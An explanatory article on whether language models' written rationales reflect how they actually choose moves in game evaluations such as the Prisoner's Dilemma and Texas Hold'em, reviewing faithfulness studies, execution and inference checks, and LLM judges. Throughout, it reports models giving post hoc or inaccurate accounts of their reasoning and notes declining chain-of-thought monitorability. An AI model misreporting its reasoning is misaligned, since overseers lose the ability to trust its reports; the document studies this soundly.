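# Whether a language model's written reasons show how it chooses its moves in game evaluations

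## What a game evaluation records and what a written reason might show

In a game evaluation, a large language model (LLM) chooses moves in a game with stated rules and payoffs, and researchers score or analyse the moves. Suppose a model is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The model writes "I will cooperate to build trust" and then outputs C. The evaluator now has a move and a rationale, which is the model's written reasons for that move.

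Many researchers read rationales like this one as a record of how the model arrived at its answer, here C. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning text and found that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's actual computation. If that assumption holds, the evaluator learns something about what the model will do in other games, and otherwise learns only that the model output C once.

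### The payoffs

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses the usual payoffs in its tournaments between LLMs and simple programs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

A best response is the move with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, C earns 3q on average and D earns 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1. D always earns q + 1 more than C, so it is the best response to every belief about the opponent. Game theorists call such a move dominant. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched to C alone would drop from 1 point to 0. The dilemma is that both players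 would prefer the 3 points they each get from mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium because a player who switched to D alone would get 5.

That analysis covers a single round, but in a repeated match the opponent can respond to a defection in later rounds, which changes the calculation. Suppose the match ends after each round with probability p, so that it lasts 1/p rounds on average, and the opponent plays Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Steady cooperation earns an average total of 3/p points. Steady defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 4 + 1/p. Cooperation therefore earns more if p is below one half. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, cooperation averages 30 points and defection 14. With a 75% chance, cooperation averages 4 and defection about 5.3.

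The same move, C, can be a blunder in one game and good play in another. Evaluators often score moves by how close they come to equilibrium. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object that these scores capture outcomes but leave out the process behind them.

### One move, four procedures

A model's decision procedure is whatever process turns the description of the game into a move. It also determines what the model would do if the game changed, so an evaluator can tell procedures apart by changing the game. Two procedures that both output C in this game are different if some change to it would lead only one of them to output D.

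Suppose a model is playing a match that has a 10% chance of ending after each round. Its opponent is a copy of the same model and cooperated last round. At least four procedures would lead the model to cooperate (C) in this round.

| Procedure | Route to C | A change that separates it from the rest | Its output after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the opponent's last move | The opponent played C | A fault in the software turns the opponent's last move into D, and the prompt explains the fault | D |
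| Calculating over the expected length of the match | Many rounds of 3 points outweigh a single 5 | The chance of ending rises from 10% to 75% | D |
| Reasoning that a similar player will choose alike | Both copies will make the same choice, and 3 beats 1 | A simple program that plays Grim Trigger replaces the copy | D, the dominant move in a single round |
| Repeating a familiar textbook answer | The wording resembles texts that recommend cooperation | The game loses its name, and its moves get new labels, with the same payoffs | Uncertain, since the familiar wording has gone |

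In each row, the other three procedures should keep choosing C, or its relabelled equivalent. The software fault, for instance, gives a calculating player no new information about the opponent's intentions. Grim Trigger punishes defection, so a calculating player still has reason to cooperate with it at 10%, while a player that relies on similarity no longer has any reason to cooperate.

A model could be repeating a textbook answer. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, did famously well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, and the literature on it is large. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked whether models play this way merely because the literature praises it, but concluded that the models' reasoning is integral to their decisions.

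"I will cooperate to build trust" best fits the calculation, since trust is useful only if there are later rounds. But a model repeating a textbook answer could easily write the same sentence. If the model still writes about trust and outputs C when the chance of ending is 75%, the calculation probably did not determine its move.

A real model may also mix procedures, and it may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, argues against treating a single output as definitive evidence about faithfulness. A decision procedure often fixes a probability of choosing C, and an evaluator needs to run each version of the game repeatedly to estimate that probability.

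### How a rationale can relate to a move

A rationale is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that determined the move. Whether it is faithful depends a good deal on which of three ways the model produced the text and the move.

The written reason may cause the move. In that case, the model writes about trust and then chooses C because those words are now part of its input. If it had argued for D instead, it would have chosen D.

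The rationale may instead be post hoc, meaning that it justifies a move that something else has already settled. For example, the model's internal state might favour C as soon as it has processed the prompt, and the model might then write the sentence about trust to fit that move. If the state had favoured D, the model would have written a reason for D.

The written reason and the move may also have a common cause without influencing each other. A prompt that calls the opponent a "partner" might separately make the model more likely to write about trust and more likely to play C. In that case, deleting the sentence about trust would not change the move, nor would pushing the model towards D change the sentence.

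A model may write its rationale before its move, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning does not necessarily cause the answer that follows it. When an LLM generates its move, it has the whole prompt available as well as the rationale, so the move can depend on the prompt directly.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) drew these patterns as causal diagrams linking the instruction, the reasoning text and the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, then tested for them by replacing a model's reasoning with random reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4% on multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition. Since GPT-4 depended on its written steps for multiplication and hardly at all for addition, a finding about rationales in one game may not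 hold in another. The test shows whether the text affects the answer, but if it has no effect, the test cannot distinguish a post hoc rationale from a common cause.

### Faithfulness, good play and honesty

A rationale can be faithful even when the move is bad. Suppose a model has been told it is in the last round and writes "my opponent cooperated last time, so I will too". If that is why it outputs C, the rationale is faithful, even though the move is dominated. Another model might output D because D was the second option in the list, but write a correct argument from dominance. Its move is good, but its rationale is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues similarly say that a model can reason incorrectly and report that reasoning faithfully. They require a faithful explanation to cover only the causally important factors and how they relate, not every internal computation.

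Faithfulness is also distinct from honesty, because a model can give a false account of its reasoning without trying to mislead anyone. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for the rough size of the sum. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added digit by digit and carried the one. That description is unfaithful, but the simplest explanation is that the model had no accurate account to give. A model can also deceive its opponent while giving the evaluator a faithful rationale, for example by writing "I will promise to cooperate and then defect for 5 points" and then doing exactly that.

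### Which text the evaluator reads

Payne and Alloui-Cros asked models for some reasoning and then a single letter, C or D, in the same answer, and collected almost 32,000 rationales. In one, a Gemini model facing a 25% chance that the game would end wrote that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, and that it should "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term".

Many current models also generate a reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Some providers return the full trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral among these providers, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full trace from the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

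For models that the big American companies host themselves, an ordinary evaluator gets at most a summary of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, a different model writes this summary. The company's newest models omit it unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with a summary on request and no access to the raw text, and Google offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini models. A few outsiders get more than a summary. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that developers shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms.

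If a summary of the model's trace leaves out the payoffs, an evaluator cannot tell from the summary whether the model never considered them or the summariser dropped them. When the model also gives a short reason in its answer, it may have already chosen its move in the trace. The short reason would then be post hoc, although it could still be faithful if it repeats the considerations that settled the move. Evaluators cannot depend on getting the full trace by asking the model to copy it into the answer, since Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse.

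### Evidence on whether written reasons are faithful

Barez and colleagues describe 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the position in their explanations and instead justified whichever answer they had picked.

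Lanham and colleagues kept the questions the same but cut the model's written reasoning short. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without written reasoning, the model could answer at least 82% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it may have relied on the reasoning where it could not answer without it. If so, rationales in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be weaker evidence of how a model chooses its moves, because the game is so well known that a model may need no written reasoning to produce one. The pattern does not always hold, though. When Fu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 random steps, its accuracy on simple addition fell from 99.6% to 27.8%.

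These experiments planted a bias or tampered with the text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary prompts instead, using 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, correctly answered No when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and cited the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In the paper's example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

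Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards Yes or No on questions of that kind. Across 15 frontier models, the rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning trace, to 13.49%, for GPT-4o-mini. Both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros. The researchers are cautious about the cause, because a change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts, which might then determine the answer. But they could partly predict the lean towards Yes or No from the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, which suggests post hoc rationales in at least some cases.

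More recent work is kinder to rationales. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of slightly different cases from health, business and ethics. Other LLMs then predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

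(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors went from 70% to 79% correct, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

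This is good evidence that a model's written reasons contain information about how it decides. It is weaker evidence that the reasons produce its moves, because a reason that only shares a cause with a move could also help an observer predict the next move. Also, none of the cases was a game with payoffs.

Models have also changed since these tests. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models and can do many more tasks without any reasoning trace. They also found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Evaluators who want to rely on a current model's written reasons will therefore have to test them in the game they are using.

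## Checking the move against the stated conclusion and the conclusion against the reasons

An evaluator can check whether a model's written rationale agrees with its move before investigating what caused the move. A rationale usually contains a stated conclusion, which is the announced move, and reasons for it. An execution check compares the actual move with the stated conclusion, and an inference check tests whether that conclusion follows from the stated reasons.

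If a model writes "I will cooperate to build trust" and then outputs C, for cooperate, its move matches its stated conclusion. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the reasons is harder, because the sentence leaves out most of the argument, including how long the match is likely to last and how much each move would earn. An evaluator who doesn't require the model to state these numbers has to guess the missing premises.

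An evaluator can prompt the model to write the chance of the game ending, the expected total from each move, and its decision on separate labelled lines. If the model writes 4 for cooperating and 5.3 for defecting but decides on C (cooperate), its conclusion contradicts its figures. In another case, the chance of ending is 75%, but the model writes 30 and 14, which are the totals against Grim Trigger at 10%. If it then decides on C, the conclusion follows from the figures, but the figures are wrong.

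### A poker test with a reference move

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, ran both checks on LLMs playing Texas Hold'em poker. Each player gets two private cards and shares up to five community cards, which are dealt in stages, each with a round of betting. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). A player with no bet to match can also check (stay in without betting).

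Poker suits these checks because a program can calculate a reasonable move from two quantities. Equity is a hand's chance of winning. Pot odds compare the price of a call with what the player could win. If the pot holds P chips, a call costs c and the hand has equity e, then a call that ends the betting has an expected gain of

eP − (1 − e)c = e(P + c) − c

Calling has a positive expected value when the chance of winning, e, is greater than the pot odds, c / (P + c), where P is the pot and c is the cost of the call. In one sample prompt, the pot is 15 chips and a call costs 10, so the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.4, and calling gains chips on average if the hand wins more than 40% of the time.

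For every decision, Wang's program estimated equity from 500 simulations and applied a fixed reference rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, call if it is above them by less than 0.05, and raise otherwise. Wang presents this as a reproducible heuristic, since computing an equilibrium for several players is intractable at this scale. The rule is weakest on raises, because pot odds compare calling with folding and do not show whether raising is better than calling. When a player can check, the pot odds are zero, so the rule recommends raising with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning, a recommendation that a competent player would often disagree with.

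Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner played 200 hands each. DeepSeek-Reasoner writes a reasoning trace without being told to. The same model filled all four seats at a table, with a different prompt in each seat. The percentages below are the shares of moves that matched the reference.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Haiku | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
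| Baseline | Output only a move | 53.1% | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Persona | Play in a "tight-aggressive" style and output only a move | 55.5% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Step by step | Write out its reasoning, then a decision line, then the move | 61.0% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| Rule supplied | Compare equity with pot odds "mentally" and output only a move | 54.6% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Supplying the rule in the prompt did not reliably help. Gemini matched the reference least often under that prompt, Haiku did only slightly better than its baseline, and DeepSeek's four rates did not differ significantly. Wang concludes that Haiku already has the rule but has difficulty applying it. But this prompt also left Haiku and Gemini without written working, which could have lowered their match rates just as much.

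To check inferences, Wang gave Haiku and DeepSeek a further prompt that required four labelled lines before the move: EQUITY, POT_ODDS, RULE and DECISION. The prompt supplied the RULE line, which was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. Each model had to estimate the numbers and decide. The "stated rule" in this experiment is therefore the evaluator's, which the model copied.

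### Finding the stated conclusion

An execution check is only as accurate as the evaluator's method of finding the conclusion. One of Wang's methods was a phrase parser, which searched the reasoning for expressions such as "should raise" or "best to call". The other was an explicit decision tag, a line on which the model had to write its decision in a fixed form, such as "DECISION: call".

| Model | Method | Responses with a readable conclusion | Moves that contradicted it |
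|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Phrase parser | 51% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Phrase parser | 76% | 22.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decision tag | 95% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Decision tag | 62% | 1.4% |

The phrase parser made errors because it took the last phrase it recognised as the conclusion, and models also discuss moves they do not intend to make. If a model wrote "I should raise. With a weaker hand it would be best to call" and then raised, the parser would record the conclusion as a call and count a contradiction. The parser also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses, so the 26.4% covers only the other half.

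The two Haiku rows probably come from different responses, because the 95% matches the separate run with labelled lines. Some of the drop from 26.4% to 0.7% may therefore be due to the prompt, but probably not much of it, because the parser easily misreads ordinary poker talk.

DeepSeek's 1.4% inconsistency rate should be treated with more caution. It covers 1,261 decisions, but 38% of the model's responses had no readable answer, because the model sometimes ended its turn before writing the labelled lines. Nobody knows whether it would have been as consistent in those responses. Evaluators should report the share of unreadable responses next to the inconsistency rate.

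A low rate is also easier to get with a tag, because the tag comes just before the move and a model can pass by repeating one word. If the prose argued for a fold but the tag and the move were both a raise, the response would pass the execution check. Only an inference check that covered the prose could detect the problem.

The measuring tool matters outside games too. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 cases in which a planted hint had led a model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A phrase search put the rate at 74.4%. When a panel of three LLMs reviewed the cases the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under the panel's judgments and seventh under Sonnet's. The phrase search counted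 any mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Inconsistency rates from two studies are hard to compare unless the text was classified in the same way in both.

### When the conclusion does not follow

Haiku did much worse on the inference check. Wang sorted the errors in which Haiku departed from the reference move. In 37.8% of them, its stated equity was badly wrong. In 33.4%, its numbers were plausible, but its decision did not follow from them under the rule it had just written. The remaining 28.8% were decisions near a threshold.

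In one of the misapplied cases, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, which is what they would be if it had to put in 10 chips to win a pot of 50 (10/60). Under the rule, it should raise if its equity is above 0.167 + 0.05, or 0.217. Haiku's equity was almost twice that, but it decided to call, so it failed the inference check. It then did call, so it passed the execution check.

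The call was not a terrible move. With a 50-chip pot and no further betting, it would gain an average of 15.2 chips (0.42 × 60 − 10). But the EQUITY, POT_ODDS and RULE lines don't explain why Haiku called instead of raising.

DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 8.4% of its 466 classifiable errors. Bad inputs made up 51.5% and close calls 40.1%. Wang argues that the missing responses probably don't explain so large a difference from Haiku, so a failure found in one model may not appear in another.

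When DeepSeek's stated equity was off by more than 0.15, it was too low about four times out of five, though random errors should be too high about as often as too low. The model may undervalue poker hands. It may also have leaned towards a cautious move from the start and written a low equity to fit it. In that case its rationale would be post hoc but would still pass the inference check. The labelled lines don't show which explanation is correct.

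This breakdown also misses some contradictions, because it only covers moves that differ from the reference. Suppose a hand's true equity is 0.60 and the pot odds are 0.25. If a model writes that the equity is 0.20, which implies a fold, and then raises, it has contradicted itself. But the raise matches the reference, so the breakdown leaves it out. An evaluator who cares about rationales should run the inference check on every decision, including those that match the reference.

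### Hedging as an unstated rule or a faulty inference

Wang attributes many of Haiku's misapplications to hedging, in which a qualitative remark about the hand overrides the rule. In 99.5% of the misapplied cases, Haiku's move was more cautious than the rule implied. Wang reasons that if the model were just bad at comparing numbers, its errors would go in both directions.

I would be natural to read the 99.5% as near-proof of a cautious streak, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

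A raise is the boldest move, so when the rule implies a raise, every mistake is a more cautious move. The rule implies a raise very often, including almost every time checking is free. A model that made mistakes at random would therefore also err mostly towards caution. To use the direction of the mistakes as evidence, an evaluator would need to know how often the rule implied each move.

Wang also tested hedging with a stricter prompt. It told Haiku to apply the rule "MECHANICALLY" to its own numbers, to give no caveats about the quality of the hand, and to raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. With this prompt, Haiku misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%.

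The stricter prompt both banned caveats and spelled out when to raise, so the result fits two explanations. Haiku may have been following an unstated rule, such as "raise only with a hand that looks strong", which the ban on caveats partly suppressed. Or it may have been trying to follow the written rule but drawing the wrong conclusion, in which case spelling out when to raise helped.

Which account is right affects whether the rationale is faithful. If the model misapplied the written rule, its rationale can still be faithful, since Barez and colleagues allow for bad reasoning that is reported accurately. If it followed an unstated rule, it left out the reason that settled its move, unless its weak-looking hand is mentioned elsewhere in the response, in which case only the RULE line is incomplete.

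An unstated rule is quite plausible here, because Haiku did not choose the RULE line and the line ignores things poker players care about, such as position and how a hand will play in later rounds. But models' caution is not always good poker sense. Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *GAMEBoT*, a benchmark of eight games, that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often folded too early, even when they could have checked for free and the prompt had warned them against it. Folding when checking is free gives up the hand and saves no chips. In another hand, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that the pot odds were "slightly in my favor", called its hand weak and folded.

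Plotting Haiku's decisions against its stated equity could help show whether it is using a threshold it doesn't state or making faulty inferences. If it is using a threshold, it should call below some level of equity and raise above it, whereas faulty inferences should leave the calls and raises more scattered.

### What LLM judges can miss

Most rationales have no labelled lines, so evaluators often ask another LLM to assess them. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for Leduc Hold'em, which uses a six-card deck, and Limit Texas Hold'em, which fixes the size of bets. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored a response 0 if the reasoning clearly pointed to a different action, 1 if it was mixed or ambiguous, and 2 if it fully supported the action.

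The five models' average scores ranged from 1.53 (Qwen2.5-3B in Leduc) to 1.88 (o4-mini in Limit). GPT-4.1-mini scored highest in Leduc, with 1.87. The researchers take the shortfall from 2 as evidence of a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model reasons soundly and then acts differently.

The averages are hard to interpret. Each model gave 20 responses, so an average score of 1.85 means it lost 3 of 40 possible points. It could have lost them through one flat contradiction and one ambiguous response, or through three ambiguous responses and no contradictions.

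A single score also merges the execution check with the inference check, and the examples in the paper show why that is a problem. In a response that Dai and colleagues print, Qwen2.5-3B concludes that a raise is optimal and then raises, so it passes the execution check. Its mistakes are in its reasons, where it calls the two of clubs and the ten of hearts a "suited connector", although the cards have different suits and are far apart in rank. Yet Dai and colleagues describe the model as reasoning that it should fold a weak hand and then raising.

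Given a king and a ten, GPT-4o wrote that the hand was too weak to continue profitably and that folding would preserve chips. It then wrote that the optimal decision was to call, but it folded. The fold contradicts its stated conclusion but fits its reasons.

The judge's grades are also open to doubt, partly because the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was one of the five players and graded its own responses. The researchers tuned its instructions on a small set of good, medium and poor examples, then tested it on 20 professional-style responses they had prepared with GPT-5. All 20 got full marks, which suggests that the judge recognises consistent reasoning, but the test did not measure how often it overlooks a contradiction in fluent text.

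*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with a rule-based checker, again in Texas Hold'em. Six LLMs scored the faithfulness of players' explanations, while the checker applied fixed criteria, such as pot odds, to the moves. The rank correlation between a judge's scores and the checker's ranged from 0.29 to 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since the judges read the reasoning and the checker did not. But agreement was even weaker after community cards had appeared and positions were more complicated, which is also when explanations more often looked like rationalisations.

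The judges agreed with one another most when they sorted explanations into categories and least when they gave absolute scores. An evaluator who needs an LLM judge would probably do better to ask it which move the text recommends, then have a program compare that move with the actual one.

### Checking intermediate answers against computed truth

GAMEBoT avoids LLM judges by asking questions that a program can answer. Before each move, the model answers two or three intermediate questions in a fixed format. In Texas Hold'em, it must look up its private hand's winning probability in a list and, once community cards appear, identify its best five-card hand. In Pong, it must work out which way the ball is moving and where it will reach the paddle. Across 17 models, those with more accurate intermediate answers generally played better.

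This method can expose false premises, which checking only the inferences would miss. LLaMA 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, a much stronger hand, and bet aggressively. The bets made sense given its written reading of the hand, even though that reading was wrong.

The method does not test the step from the intermediate answers to the move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best intermediate score in Pong, 0.97 out of 1, but in actual play it scored only 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.45 for GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues found in the logs that Claude predicted the ball's position accurately but kept trying to centre the paddle on it, despite an instruction to use the paddle's corner. Because the game skips frames, exact centring was sometimes impossible, so the paddle swung back and forth around its target and occasionally missed the ball.

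A program also cannot mark answers that the model fails to write in the required form. In Connect4, DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by 7 to 3 and tied 8 to 8 with o1-preview, but its intermediate score was only 0.176, compared with 0.396 for Gemini and 0.854 for o1-preview. The researchers attributed this to long, hesitant reasoning that often left out the intermediate results. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether DeepSeek-R1 understood the positions.

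### The answer format can change the move

Fixed formats make rationales easier to check, but they can also affect what the model does. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five decisions from four economic games. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum to give someone else. The models either named any amount in the permitted range or chose from 21 listed options.

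Across four models and five decisions, multiple choice significantly shifted the average decision in 11 of 20 comparisons (55%), though the share of individual choices that changed may be different. An evaluator could therefore reach a different conclusion about a model's generosity or willingness to take risks just by listing the options.

Multiple choice also made the smaller models less coherent. In a task that involved dividing points between two risky accounts, the researchers scored how consistent each model's choices were with pursuing a single goal, where 1 is perfectly consistent. Llama's score fell from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen's from 0.980 to 0.902, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek stayed at 1.

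The researchers recommend open-ended answers wherever the task allows them. A decision tag is compatible with this, because it can fix where the answer goes without listing the possible answers. The researchers also required their open-ended answers to appear in a fixed form, such as a number inside double brackets. In poker, the rules define the possible moves whether or not the tag lists them.

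Labelled lines for the reasons may have a larger effect, because they make a model calculate quantities that it might otherwise ignore. Wang's poker study acknowledges that its labelled prompt may have changed the models' behaviour. An evaluator can test for this by running the same positions with and without the labelled lines and comparing how often the model chooses each move. If the frequencies differ, the written reasons may not apply to play under the prompt without those lines.

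### A post hoc rationale can pass both checks

Suppose a model playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma writes that the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, that cooperating will average 30 points and defecting 14, and that it will cooperate. It then outputs C. The figures are right, the conclusion follows from them and the move matches the conclusion.

This proves that the text is consistent with the move, but not that the calculation produced it. A model that settled on C as soon as it recognised the game could write the same lines, because a model familiar with the game can easily construct a sound argument for C. If anything, consistency should be easy for a model that writes its reasons to justify a move, since it can pick the reasons that fit.

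A failure is more informative than a pass. If the stated reasons imply D and the model outputs C, then either it misapplied those reasons or something else determined the move. A pass doesn't show whether the reasons affected the move. To find that out, an evaluator has to do more than compare texts, for instance by removing the reasoning to see whether the move changes, or by examining whether the model's internal beliefs match its actions.

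## Comparing what rationales say with how the model plays

A single rationale that fits a model's move shows little about how the model chose it, but thousands of rationales might show a pattern. Researchers often label each rationale by theme, such as whether it mentions the opponent, and check whether the model plays differently when the theme appears. If a model defects more often when it writes about its opponent, they may infer that thinking about the opponent affects its moves.

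Payne and Alloui-Cros defend this inference most fully. Their seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments included models from OpenAI, Google and (in the last one) Anthropic. The chance of a match ending after each round was 10% in four tournaments, 25% in two and 75% in one. They concluded from almost 32,000 rationales that a model reaches its decision by writing the rationale. They argue this from the order in which the model writes, correlations between themes and moves, and mistakes in the rationales that carry through to the moves.

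### Labelling the rationales

Two LLMs, a Gemini model and Claude 3 Haiku, labelled a random 10% of the rationales. They recorded whether each one mentioned the time horizon (how long the match might last) and whether it included a view of how the opponent plays.

The two coders agreed on 86.6% of the opponent labels, which sounds better than it is. Gemini found opponent modelling in 73.0% of rationales and Claude in 85.5%. If they had handed out labels at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 66.3% of the time (0.73 × 0.855 + 0.27 × 0.145). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

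(0.866 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.60

The kappa for the horizon labels was 0.75. The coders disagreed about the opponent labels mainly because Gemini counted only explicit hypotheses, such as that the opponent was playing Tit for Tat, while Claude counted any reason that depended on the opponent's moves. The main comparisons used only labels on which both coders agreed. That probably removed many rationales of the form "they cooperated, so I will", which are among the most common reasons a player could give.

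### The rationale comes before the move

Payne and Alloui-Cros's prompt asked for the reasoning before the move. They argue that an LLM's thinking and writing are a single activity, so the rationale is "the pathway, not the echo", meaning that the model reaches its move by writing the rationale rather than explaining the move afterwards.

The rationale comes before the printed letter, so the letter cannot have influenced it. But the rationale could still be post hoc, because the model could have chosen its move while processing the prompt or, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a separate reasoning trace.

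The fact that a rationale comes before a move is not enough to show that the model used it to choose the move. If an evaluator asked for a limerick about the game and then a move, the limerick would also come first, but nobody would conclude that the model used it to decide.

### Themes that correlate with cooperation

More data supports the argument from correlations. This table gives the share of cooperative moves, with the number of rationales in brackets. In the "noisy" tournament, the researchers kept adding a program that plays at random.

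| Model | Chance of ending | Rationale models the opponent | Rationale does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10% | 82.8% (198) | 94.1% (17) |
| Gemini | 10%, noisy | 82.8% (227) | 94.4% (18) |
| Gemini | 25% | 73.7% (57) | 100% (13) |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.3% (44) | 0% (103) |
| OpenAI | 10% | 86.1% (216) | 100% (27) |
| OpenAI | 10%, noisy | 81.5% (178) | 100% (24) |
| OpenAI | 25% | 95.9% (270) | 100% (44) |
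| OpenAI | 75% | 100% (1) | 100% (10) |

Both companies' models cooperated less when they modelled the opponent, except at 75%. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that if the models were only justifying their moves after the fact, their style would not need to change so predictably.

Some of the cells contain too few moves to support firm conclusions. Gemini's 94.1% cooperation rate at 10% is 16 moves out of 17. Even if its true rate were 82.8% with or without opponent modelling, it would cooperate in at least 16 of 17 cases about 18% of the time. OpenAI's 27 out of 27 is harder to attribute to chance, since the same reasoning gives a probability of about 2%, although moves from the same match are not really independent. OpenAI's row at 25% also looks unreliable, because it implies that the models cooperated about 96% of the time, but their overall rates in the two tournaments at 25% were 80% and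 87%.

The larger problem is that a post hoc rationale should correlate with the move, because it is written to fit the move. Once a model has settled on D, the opponent's behaviour is the obvious reason to give, whereas it can justify C by writing about mutual benefit without discussing the opponent at all.

The researchers' best comparison looks only at moves made just after the opponent defected. When OpenAI's models modelled the opponent in their rationales, they retaliated 76.2% of the time (96 of 126 moves), and when they did not, they never retaliated (0 of 23). Restricting the comparison this way is an improvement because the opponent's last move is the same in both groups. Still, it is hard to justify retaliating without mentioning the opponent, so a model that chose its move first and wrote its reasons afterwards would produce the same split. Gemini, however, did retaliate without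 modelling the opponent, in about 73 of 86 cases.

Coding by theme can also fail to separate reasons to cooperate from reasons to defect. Gemini cooperated less when it mentioned the horizon at 25% (62.5% against 81.6% when it didn't), about equally at 10% (87.2% against 85.3%), and far more in the noisy tournament (93.4% against 13.6%, though only 22 rationales there didn't mention the horizon). The label "mentions the horizon" covers both a long match, which is a reason to cooperate, and a short one, which is a reason to defect. Coders would learn more by recording which move each reason supports.

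### How the history of a match can create a correlation

A theme and a move can also be correlated because something else in the game affects both, which statisticians call confounding. In the following invented example, a model mentions its opponent more often and cooperates less often after a defection, but mentioning the opponent makes no difference to its move.

| Opponent's last move | Mentions the opponent? | Rationales | Cooperative moves | Share |
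|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| C | No | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| D | Yes | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| D | No | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Both combined | Yes | 100 | 34 | 34% |
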